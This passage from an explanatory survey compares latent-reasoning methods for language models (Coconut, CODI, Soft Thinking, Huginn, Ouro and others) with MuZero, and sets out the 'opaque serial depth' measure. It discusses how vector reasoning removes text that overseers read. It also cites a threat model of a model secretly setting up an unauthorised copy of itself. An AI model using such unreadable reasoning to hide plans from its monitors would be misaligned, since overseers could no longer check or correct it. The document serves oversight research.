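$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}}\,\big|$$

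The first two terms measure how well the model predicts the text in each task, and the last measures the gap between the vectors over the model's $M$ layers. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that the last term moves the student's vectors towards the teacher's without adjusting the teacher's. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the three terms.

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step, "6 × 3 = 18", out of the teacher's solution, so the teacher has to compute the product from "4 + 2 = 6" and the question. If that step were included, the teacher might copy the 18 to the colon, and its vectors there would no longer reflect any reasoning.

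Like Coconut's thoughts, CODI's six have no targets of their own. Training requires the student to be in the right state at the colon, and any series of vectors that produces that state is acceptable.

### Vectors that fit the model's input

Hidden states are awkward inputs because the first layer has learned to read word embeddings, while the top layer has learned to produce vectors from which $W$ can predict the next word. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) point out that small models often use the same matrix for embedding words and for scoring them, which helps to align hidden states with embeddings. Models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually have separate matrices, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the two are then hard to align even with extensive retraining.

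Their method, Soft Thinking, needs no training. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual, but instead of sampling one token, it averages the embeddings of all the likely ones, weighted by probability:

$$\tilde e_{t+1} = \sum_{k} p_k\, e(k)$$

In the box problem, the input after "4" would be $0.6\,e(+) + 0.4\,e(\times)$. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains that an unmodified model can use this input because a weighted average of embeddings always lies between them, so it stays within the region that the model's vocabulary spans.

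The model was still not trained on such mixtures, and it can start repeating itself after many of them. Zhang and colleagues add a stopping rule to prevent this. At each step, the software calculates the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one token has most of the probability. After a set number of low-entropy steps in a row, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

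*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports probing experiments in which models relied mostly on the token with the highest weight in the mixture to predict the next step. After $0.6\,e(+) + 0.4\,e(\times)$, such a model would continue much as if it had written "+". This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' expectation that the mixtures would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Mixing tokens evidently doesn't help much if the model has never learned to use the information in the mixture. Adding some randomness to the weights improved the results.

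Soft Thinking's reasoning is also easier to read than Coconut's. Anyone can list the tokens in a mixture with their weights, and this list fully determines the next input. Changing the weights partway through a run could change the rest of it. The mixtures are therefore a kind of readable bottleneck, although weighted lists are harder to follow than sentences.

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, train a small network to close the gap instead. Their HybridAgent switches between latent reasoning and text, which it needs for searching the web or running code. In latent mode, the next input is the hidden state plus a learned correction:

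$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The model enters latent mode by writing a marker and leaves when the corrected vector is closer to the exit marker's embedding than to any other token's. In fine-tuning, each latent step replaces a particular token of a written solution, and the loss pulls the corrected vector towards that token's embedding. So HybridAgent first trains its latent steps on word targets, which Coconut and CODI never do.

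Zou and colleagues then train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The usual algorithms compare the probability of each sampled token before and after an update. A latent vector has no such probability, because the model computes it without sampling. They show that the algorithm can leave the latent steps out of this comparison and use only the sampled tokens, as long as it replays the recorded vectors exactly. The reward then influences the latent steps only through the text that follows them.

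### Planning in vectors, with text on the side

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, divide the work between two networks. In their system, PLaT, a Planner computes a series of latent states from the question, and a separate Decoder turns each state into a short piece of text. In the main version, each state is one vector and each piece has at most eight tokens:

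$$s_k = \phi\big(\mathrm{Planner}(x, s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})\big) \qquad\qquad y_k \sim \mathrm{Decoder}(s_k)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_k$ is the text, and $\phi$ is a small network that converts the Planner's output into a form the Planner can take as input. In the box problem, the Decoder might turn $s_1$ into "4 + 2 = 6" and $s_2$ into "6 × 3 = 18". The Planner never takes this text as input, so changing "4 + 2 = 6" to "4 + 2 = 7" would leave $s_2$ unchanged.

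That makes the Decoder a side decoder like Dreamer's, except that its text can determine how long the Planner runs, though not what the Planner computes. The software checks the decoded text for "The answer is:" and ends the run once the answer is complete.

PLaT's loss compares the decoded text with a written solution, piece by piece, and trains both networks together. The Decoder receives neither the question nor the earlier pieces, so $s_1$ must contain all the information required to write "4 + 2 = 6". Chen and colleagues found some support for this kind of training. In their experiments, latent steps kept more information when a decoder had to recover the written step from them than when the loss forced them close to an encoding of that step. HybridAgent's fine-tuning resembles the second approach, but its models are far larger than GPT-2 and it matches single tokens, so the finding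 may not apply to it.

The comparison with Dreamer is limited because the two decoders learn to reproduce different things. Dreamer's decoder learns from camera images of what really happened. PLaT's decoder learns from example solutions, many of them generated by GPT-4. These show how a problem can be solved but don't record how PLaT solved it. PLaT's decoder also samples its text, so decoding the same latent state twice can produce different wording or even a different calculation.

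### Looping before each token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the loop within a single position. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters, and its layers form three groups. The prelude $P$ turns the input tokens into vectors, the recurrent block $R$ runs as many times as the user chooses, and the coda $C$ turns the result into probabilities for the next token:

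$$\mathbf e = P(\mathbf x) \qquad \mathbf s_0 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I) \qquad \mathbf s_i = R(\mathbf e, \mathbf s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,r \qquad \mathbf p = C(\mathbf s_r)$$

The prelude and the coda have two layers each, and the recurrent block has four. With 32 loops, a token passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the model stores only eight.

The initial state $\mathbf s_0$ is random, and the block receives the embedded input $\mathbf e$ again in every loop, so the state tends to settle in the same place whatever its starting value. If the block received the input only at the start, the result would depend too heavily on $\mathbf s_0$. Geiping and colleagues compare the process to solving a problem by repeated small corrections, each of which uses the original problem again.

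In training, Huginn runs a random number of loops for each batch of text, 32 on average and occasionally many more, so that it works with whatever number the user later picks. Backpropagation covers only the last eight loops, so its memory use stays constant however many loops run. The model learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text, so it doesn't need the worked solutions that Coconut, CODI and PLaT require.

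More loops take more time and memory. Each loop is another full pass through the block (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026), and standard software stores a separate set of attention vectors for each one. Huginn can reduce the memory use by sharing stored vectors between loops.

Huginn can also write a chain of thought, and Geiping and colleagues present looping as an addition to written reasoning. An overseer would still have the same kind of text to read, but much more unseen computation could go into each token.

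| Method | Where the loop runs | What the next step receives | What the training loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Across positions | Last hidden state | The text after the thoughts |
| CODI | Across positions | Last hidden state, through a small network | Written solution and answer, plus the vectors at one colon |
| Soft Thinking | Across positions | Weighted average of word embeddings | Nothing, since it needs no training |
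| HybridAgent | Across positions, alternating with text | Last hidden state plus a correction | Text, plus the embeddings of the replaced tokens (in fine-tuning) |
| PLaT | Across positions, in the Planner | The Planner's latent states | The text decoded from each state |
| Huginn | Within one position | The block's last state and the embedded input | The next token |

Zhu and colleagues describe a "pondering" model that averages word embeddings, much as Soft Thinking does, but repeats the averaging several times within one position before it predicts a token.

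### Coconut's update beside MuZero's

Coconut resembles MuZero most closely in how it gets from one vector to the next. Write $F_\theta$ for the whole stack of layers, read off at the latest position, and the two updates are

$$\text{MuZero: } \; r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } \; h_t = F_\theta\big(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\, h_i,\dots,h_{t-1}\big)$$

The following comparison is an inference from these equations and from how each system trains, not a finding of either paper. In both systems, a learned function turns vectors into a new vector, then takes its own output as input. Neither loss has a target for the new vector itself. Both systems train it through outputs that the network later computes from it, by backpropagation through the whole series of steps. The vectors are hard to read in both systems because training optimizes them only to be useful to the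 rest of the network, not to make sense to a person.

In Schrittwieser and colleagues' loss, every state MuZero imagines has its own targets, whereas the training signal for Coconut's thoughts comes only from the text after the last thought. This may be part of why MuZero can learn without a readable version of its states, while Coconut fails without written solutions. The systems differ in so many other ways that the equations alone can't confirm this explanation.

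Coconut's update takes no action as input and outputs no reward. Of the five items that MuZero's search stores for each action, Coconut has a counterpart only to the latent state. An overseer can list the named moves in MuZero's search, but Coconut's thoughts have no labels, so a log of its reasoning would be a numbered list of vectors. However, Coconut has a component that MuZero lacks, the matrix $W$ that it uses to write its answer. Researchers can apply $W$ to a thought to see which words score highest.

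The updates also differ in how much of the past they can use. MuZero's dynamics function receives one state and one action, so that state must contain everything else that affects the rest of an imagined line of play. Coconut's layers can also use the question and every earlier thought. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered one latent step at a time in Coconut and CODI models and measured the effect on later steps. The strongest effects often skipped the steps in between, whereas in written reasoning they mostly ran from one step to the next. Even a perfect translation of a single thought could therefore miss information that the model would draw from an earlier one, while a translation of a MuZero state would, if perfect, include everything the dynamics function carries forward except the next action.

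Huginn's update, $\mathbf s_i = R(\mathbf e, \mathbf s_{i-1})$, looks even more like MuZero's, since it combines the previous state with one other input. But $\mathbf e$ stays the same in every loop, while MuZero receives a new action at every step. Ten MuZero steps therefore represent ten moves into the future, whereas ten Huginn loops all go into choosing the same token.

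## Does giving up readable steps make the systems more capable?

Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the decoder, and Hao and colleagues left out the words, because they expected better results without them. Both groups got good results, but it is hard to tell how much the unreadable steps contributed, since each system also differed in other ways from the systems it was compared with.

### MuZero's record

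In games against AlphaZero, with both systems running 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched it at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether errors in the learned model would add up over longer searches. MuZero had trained on Go searches lasting about a tenth of a second. When given ten seconds per move, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which had the same time and used the real rules.

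For the 57 Atari games, a score of 100% equals that of a human tester.

| Agent | Frames of play used | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (no model) | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20.0 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER (no model) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the games. It beat SimPLe, the agent that predicts whole frames, in every game. The Reanalyze version searches its old games again with the newest network to produce fresh training targets without new play.

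Searching for longer helped much less in Atari games than in Go. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of search. If so, an overseer might learn little about why the agent acted from even a perfectly readable Atari rollout, because the network would often have chosen the same action without searching.

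### Did leaving out the decoder help?

The argument for leaving out the decoder is that it frees the network's capacity for what planning needs. An Atari frame, as MuZero receives it, has 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers. A model trained to predict frames has to predict all of them, including the many that describe only scenery. MuZero's targets for the same step are a reward, a value and a probability for each of at most 18 actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that earlier latent models, which learned to reconstruct images, still used most of their capacity on detail that might not matter. Training the model separately from the planner also means that the model isn't adapted to planning.

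But images also give a network far more to learn from than rewards do, which Wu and colleagues see as the benefit of Dreamer's decoder. Comparing whole agents can't settle whether the extra training signal outweighs the wasted capacity. SimPLe scored lower than MuZero in every game, but it also used different methods to learn and to choose actions.

In a more controlled test, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept MuZero's network but replaced its training objective with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and removed the search. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score than MuZero. The result supports learning with a model and a search, but it doesn't show whether leaving out a decoder helps, because neither version had one.

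Guei and colleagues came closest to isolating the decoder's effect. They added a decoder to MuZero and found no significant change in its play overall, though their Atari agents also had an extra loss term. This suggests that a decoder reduces a planner's performance little, if at all, at least in games. MuZero's main gain over AlphaZero was that it could learn Atari games without being given the rules, and a learned model can do that with a decoder attached.

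### Coconut against written reasoning

A written chain of thought is harder to separate from the system's performance, because the model uses it to compute the next step. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, to compare Coconut with written reasoning on three tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories with names such as "yumpus" and "rempus". ProsQA is harder than ProntoQA because its facts form a network with many paths that don't lead to the answer.

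The table gives each version's accuracy, with the average number of tokens it generated in brackets. The count includes continuous thoughts but not filler tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No reasoning steps | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
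| Coconut's staged training, without thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Coconut's staged training, with filler tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

On the maths problems, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning, but its accuracy was almost nine points lower. On ProsQA, its accuracy was almost 20 points higher, and it used an even smaller fraction of the tokens. The model that wrote out its reasoning often invented links between categories on ProsQA, and it did barely better than a model with no reasoning steps.

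Nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA came from its staged training rather than its continuous thoughts. The models in the last two rows went through the same training but never fed a hidden state back in as input. One answered immediately, and the other received identical filler tokens in place of the thoughts. Both came within two points of Coconut on ProsQA. Continuous thoughts clearly help on GSM8K, where they beat filler tokens by ten points, but Coconut still does worse than written reasoning on that task.

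Coconut's weakness in maths persisted in larger models. Zou and colleagues used it to train two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. With 8 billion parameters, the Coconut model solved 51.4% of them, while the same base model trained on written reasoning solved 78.2%. With 14 billion, the figures were 61.2% and 83.8%. This comparison favours text, because the written-reasoning models could also use tools such as a Python interpreter. Zou and colleagues also used Coconut as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason than its inventors to get the best results from it.

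### More loops before each token

Recurrent depth keeps the written chain of thought and adds computation for each token. When Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on GSM8K problems, it wrote out its working. It solved none of them with one loop, but with 32 loops it solved 34.8% under strict scoring and 42.1% under lenient scoring. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Huginn had to answer without written working, and extra loops did not make up for the loss.

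Geiping and colleagues also trained a second version of Huginn on the same data, with only one pass through the recurrent block. After 180 billion tokens of training, this version solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9.0%. Huginn ran the block 32 times, so the comparison shows that extra computation helps, but not whether looping is the best way to use it. They estimate that training Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion.

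Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*. They trained a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters, in which each layer could run up to three times and learned when to stop. They compared it with an ordinary 36-layer model, which does as much computation as the looped model does when every layer runs three times. They measured maths performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of the reference text. A lower figure means better prediction.

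| Model | Maths, bits per byte | Commonsense questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no loops | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| 12 layers, up to 3 loops each | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| 36 layers, no loops | 1.801 | 52.3% |
| 12 layers, loops and added memory | 1.616 | 51.1% |

The looped model did better than the 36-layer model at maths but worse on commonsense questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. Using seven loops instead of three improved the maths result by only 1.7%. Adding a memory bank of learned vectors that the layers can read from (last row) recovered part of the commonsense gap. Frey and colleagues call the results preliminary because the models are small and predicting a solution well does not show that a model can solve the problem.

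In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn was trained on. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters and runs all its layers four times. It scored 82.4% on MATH500, against 59.6% for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.4%, against 73.2% for the Qwen3 model.

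Ouro has fewer parameters than the 4-billion-parameter model, which matters on devices with little memory. It did not save computation, because four passes through its 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion. The two models trained on different data, and Ouro's later training included many worked solutions, which may explain some of its lead in maths.

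Running more loops than were used in training can make a model less accurate. One version of the larger Ouro model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, was trained to write long chains of thought. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in maths and science, that version scored 19.0% with one loop, 76.4% with four and 39.3% with eight.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also used invented data to separate remembering facts from working with them. In one experiment, they trained small models on biographies of fictional people and found that looped and ordinary models both memorised about 2 bits per parameter. In the other, models evaluated long arithmetic expressions, using remainders after division by 23, without writing out intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8% right. A three-layer model that ran its layers four times, and so did the same amount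 of computation, got 92.2%. This is good evidence that reusing layers can itself help, although the benefit depended on the arrangement, since a six-layer model that ran its layers twice got only 35.1%.

Huginn shows a similar weakness in stored knowledge. More loops can help a model use a fact, but they can't supply one it never learned. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on elementary science questions, Huginn trailed OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, by eight points. The gap shrank to about four when both models received a relevant fact with each question.

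### What has held latent reasoning back

Beyond the limit on stored facts, the main obstacles are in training. People have written an enormous amount of text that shows reasoning step by step. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, points out that no such collection exists for continuous thoughts. When Coconut was trained without written solutions to learn from, it solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than a model with no reasoning steps. On ProntoQA it scored 52.4%, while the model with no reasoning steps scored 93.8%.

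HybridAgent, the system that switches between vectors and text, avoids this problem by using the embeddings of written words as targets for its latent steps, so its vectors may hold little that words could not. Zou and colleagues replaced each latent vector with the embedding of the nearest token while the model was solving MATH500 problems. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.2% in the 14-billion-parameter version and from 84.6% to 82.6% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Using random tokens instead cut accuracy to below 45% in both versions, so the model was using the content of its latent steps. On this test, the nearest tokens preserved most of the content it needed.

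Training is also slower, because each continuous thought depends on the one before it. If every position in a 4,096-token document took a hidden state from the previous position, the model would need 4,096 passes in sequence, where an ordinary transformer needs one. Huginn avoids this because its loops run within each position, so all 4,096 positions can go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on. MuZero's training does compute latent states in sequence, but only for five steps. This comparison is an inference from the training methods, but it suggests that MuZero's success is weak evidence about how slow it would be to train long latent chains.

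Looping in parallel still takes time. According to the Aether essay, training runs rarely last more than six months. A deeper model takes longer to process each batch of data, so it gets through fewer batches in that period. Developers can use larger batches, but the returns diminish sharply beyond a certain size.

Repeated layers can also make training fail. In Geiping and colleagues' first attempt at Huginn, the recurrent block mixed the tokens until they all had the same hidden state. In the second attempt, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops did no better than one. Rearranging the normalisation layers and lowering the learning rate fixed both problems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but reduced them to four because the loss kept spiking. They also tried reinforcement learning on the finished models and saw no significant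 gain. Part of the trouble was that software for generating answers quickly is designed to run the same number of steps for every token, while Ouro can stop looping early.

### Would competition overcome these obstacles?

Some of these drawbacks matter less as training methods change. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that pre-training, where a model learns to predict existing text, used to take about 100 times as much computation as everything after it. xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two stages had received equal amounts. In reinforcement learning, which takes up much of the later stage, a model has to generate its answers one step at a time anyway, so it matters less that latent steps are sequential. A company could pre-train an ordinary transformer and teach it latent reasoning afterwards, as Hao and colleagues and Zou and colleagues did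 on a small scale.

Companies would then have to decide whether to give up readable text. The essay lists commercial reasons to keep it. Developers and customers use the chain of thought to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and companies can use it to detect misuse. But the essay also says companies probably wouldn't keep readable text for long if models reasoning in vectors turned out to be much more capable. A reader's comment below the essay predicts that every AI company would adopt such a breakthrough once it had dealt with any immediate bad behaviour.

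The prediction is plausible, but it covers only what companies would do if latent reasoning made models much more capable, and gives no reason to think it will. When the essay appeared, before the reports about OpenAI's Astra, its author took the lack of any such model working at scale as evidence of how hard the problem is. The prediction also doesn't specify what kind of gain would be enough. A company might give up readable text to greatly reduce running costs, even if its models became no better at solving problems.

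### Cheaper, more accurate, or able to solve more?

People who call latent reasoning "more powerful" may mean that it uses less computation, gives more correct answers, or can solve problems that written reasoning can't. HybridAgent offers some evidence on each, at a larger scale than the original Coconut experiments.

The most consistent evidence is that latent reasoning is more efficient. Zou and colleagues report that HybridAgent used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens than similar models trained to reason only in text, and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. It still wrote most of its steps as text, with only 37% latent in the 8-billion-parameter version. Replacing the latent vectors with nearby words hardly affected its accuracy on MATH500, so some of the efficiency gain may come from a terser style of reasoning, which a text model could perhaps learn too.

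Looped models save parameters instead, but the separate attention vectors they normally store for each loop take up memory. According to *LoopCoder-v2*, this makes many designs impractical on small devices when the number of loops is high, even though small devices are where having fewer parameters would help most. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that Ouro can reduce this problem by keeping only the last loop's vectors while it writes its answer. This cuts the memory needed for the vectors to a quarter and leaves its GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 78.9%. Keeping only the first loop's vectors cuts the score to 18.7%.

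Gains in accuracy depend on the task. On MATH500, the 14-billion-parameter HybridAgent scored 88.2%, against 87.4% for the best text-only method. Zou and colleagues give an average margin of error of 3.8 points for HybridAgent's maths results, so this lead could be chance. On WebWalker, which tests whether an agent can find information by navigating websites, HybridAgent scored 49.5%, against 40.5% for the best text-only method, a lead well beyond the margin of error. HybridAgent still has to write its searches as text, so this gain comes from a mixture of latent and text reasoning.

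To show that latent reasoning can solve problems written reasoning can't, a text model would have to fail even when allowed to write as much as it needed. The arithmetic experiment with looped layers doesn't show this, because it didn't allow written working. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that neuralese must be strictly more powerful in the limit, since a model with both options can do everything a text-only model can and also use long hidden chains where they are more efficient. But being more efficient doesn't mean it can solve more problems, because a text-only model might reach the same answer by writing for longer.

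Hao and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect new abilities, which is that a vector might keep several lines of reasoning open, while a written step commits the model to one. To test this on ProsQA, they made Coconut return to words after one or two thoughts and looked at the probabilities of the categories it might name next. In one puzzle, the leading candidate after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category that followed from a different candidate, so it had not committed to the earlier leader. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Yet the version of GPT-2 with no thoughts solved 95.5% of the same puzzles, so most of them can be solved without whatever Coconut gains from searching this way.

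Zou and colleagues also gave HybridAgent and a text-only agent up to 64 attempts at each of 100 hard maths and science questions. With 14 billion parameters, HybridAgent answered 76.7% of them correctly at least once, compared with 66.7% for the text-only agent. The text-only agent may be unable to solve some of those questions as trained, but a larger text model, or the same one with longer written reasoning or better training, might solve them.

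## How much computation can run between readable points?

A text model can do more computation in sequence by writing for longer, but it produces a readable token after each short stretch. A model that reasons in vectors can do as many steps without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this difference by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a readable intermediate step.

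### Rounds of work

If the warehouse robot has to add up the weights of eight boxes, it can add them in pairs, then add the pair totals, then add the last two sums. This takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the additions within a round don't depend on each other and can run at the same time. The number of rounds is the computation's depth. If every step needs the result of the step before and there is no shortcut, eight steps have a depth of eight, and extra processors don't reduce it.

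A transformer does many computations in parallel in each layer, but its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence before the next token. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues consider, among other problems, working out where five objects end up after a series of shuffles. Under an unproven but widely believed assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this for arbitrarily long series if it answers immediately. It can if it first writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the series.

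Extra width can't replace depth. Filler tokens give a model more positions, but according to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), all the added computation happens inside one pass. The paper also proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens or a few latent steps. Coconut's results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Its continuous thoughts clearly outperformed filler tokens on maths problems but only barely on ProsQA, where a single pass may be deep enough for most puzzles.

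Overseers hope that dangerous plans also require many sequential steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a task such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model probably requires developing a strategy and revising it many times. A model that can do little serial computation between readable points would have to do some of that work in its text. It could still carry out a harmful act that needs little thought without writing out its reasoning.

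### From gates to Gemma

Counting layers would be the simplest measure of depth, but designers disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead, a measure from complexity theory. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, or gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function $f$:

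$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ for } f}\;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

The circuit must not be vastly larger than the network. Otherwise, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network count as shallow.

To get from depth to opaque depth, someone has to mark which points in the computation are readable. The system's inputs and outputs always are. For each readable point $u$, let $f^u$ be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. Then

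$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u \text{ readable}} \mathrm{Depth}(f^u)$$

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, counting every token as readable. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 22 of the 26 layers look back over only the last 512 tokens, and each contributes 169 gates. The other four look back over the whole text of $T$ tokens and contribute $151 + 2\log_2 T$ each. Reading the input and choosing the output add 48:

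$$22 \times 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 48 = 4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$$

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the total is 4,490 gates. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight more, because attention sums over the tokens in pairs.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4 billion | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
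| 12 billion | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27 billion | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The last column comes from a program released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It takes seconds instead of the hours needed to calculate by hand, but it misses some shortcuts, so its figures are about 28% higher. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The program returned 4,096, and they conclude that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones that take similar compute to run. But their example had 28 layers and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma has 48, so much of the gap comes from the number of layers.

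### Who decides what is readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether to mark a point as readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the computation from that point alone. The other is to look at how the point was trained. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably means roughly what it appears to mean, unless later training changes that.

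Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a stricter rule. Most of them work at Redwood Research, which wants AI developers to report the resulting figure. A step counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
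- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Developers have not retrained the model to use the outputs as a code for some other kind of data.

As a safeguard, they also exclude any step that training backpropagates through, because small adjustments could then turn that step into whatever is useful to the next layer.

The two groups disagree about Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of word embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixtures as readable because they are still made of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because pre-training never gave such a mixture a meaning. After 1,000 steps of Soft Thinking, the computation between readable points is one pass deep on the first view and about 1,000 passes deep on the second.

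The groups also count gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several operations at once. With these gates, the bound for the smallest Gemma model falls from 4,490 to 1,954. A depth figure is therefore useful only for comparison with others calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers in each hidden state and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

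$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, this comes to 85 gates per layer for a million tokens of text and 75 for a thousand. Because the figure changes so little, layers are a good enough unit for comparing architectures.

### Reasoning for longer in different architectures

Take a model with 48 layers and let it reason for $n$ steps.

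If a 48-layer model writes a token at each step, the computation between readable points is 48 layers deep no matter how much it writes, because the top layer's output can reach the bottom layer only through a written token.

A 48-layer model that runs its whole stack $r$ times before each token has a depth of $48r$. The larger Ouro model does this with $r = 4$, for a depth of 192. Huginn repeats only its four middle layers, so its depth is $4 + 4r$. Neither depth changes with how much the model writes.

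With $k$ continuous thoughts, as in Coconut, the model uses one pass for each thought and one more to turn the last thought into text. It produces nothing readable between these passes, so the depth is $48(k+1)$.

| 48-layer model | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Written tokens, four loops each | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| Continuous thoughts | 528 | 4,848 | 48,048 |

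Six thoughts, the number CODI uses, would give a depth of 336 layers, less than twice Ouro's. The depth of small latent-reasoning models grows with every step of reasoning, but they are not yet especially deep.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the general pattern for $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and $T$ tokens, of which $T_{\text{cot}}$ are reasoning steps:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
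|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network in place of attention | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous thoughts | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Memory of unreadable vectors kept between conversations | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A recurrent network passes its state from one token to the next within a layer, so each new token adds one step to the longest path. Each continuous thought adds a whole stack of layers to the path.

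Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the parameters active for each token. If training compute kept growing at its past rate of five times a year, depth would double every three to four years. A developer can double depth at once by running the whole stack of layers twice.

### When loops share their memory

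The constant figure for looped models depends on how they store attention vectors. Normally each loop stores its own, so the first loop at a new token reads only what earlier tokens produced in their first loop, and nothing passes from a late loop back to an early one.

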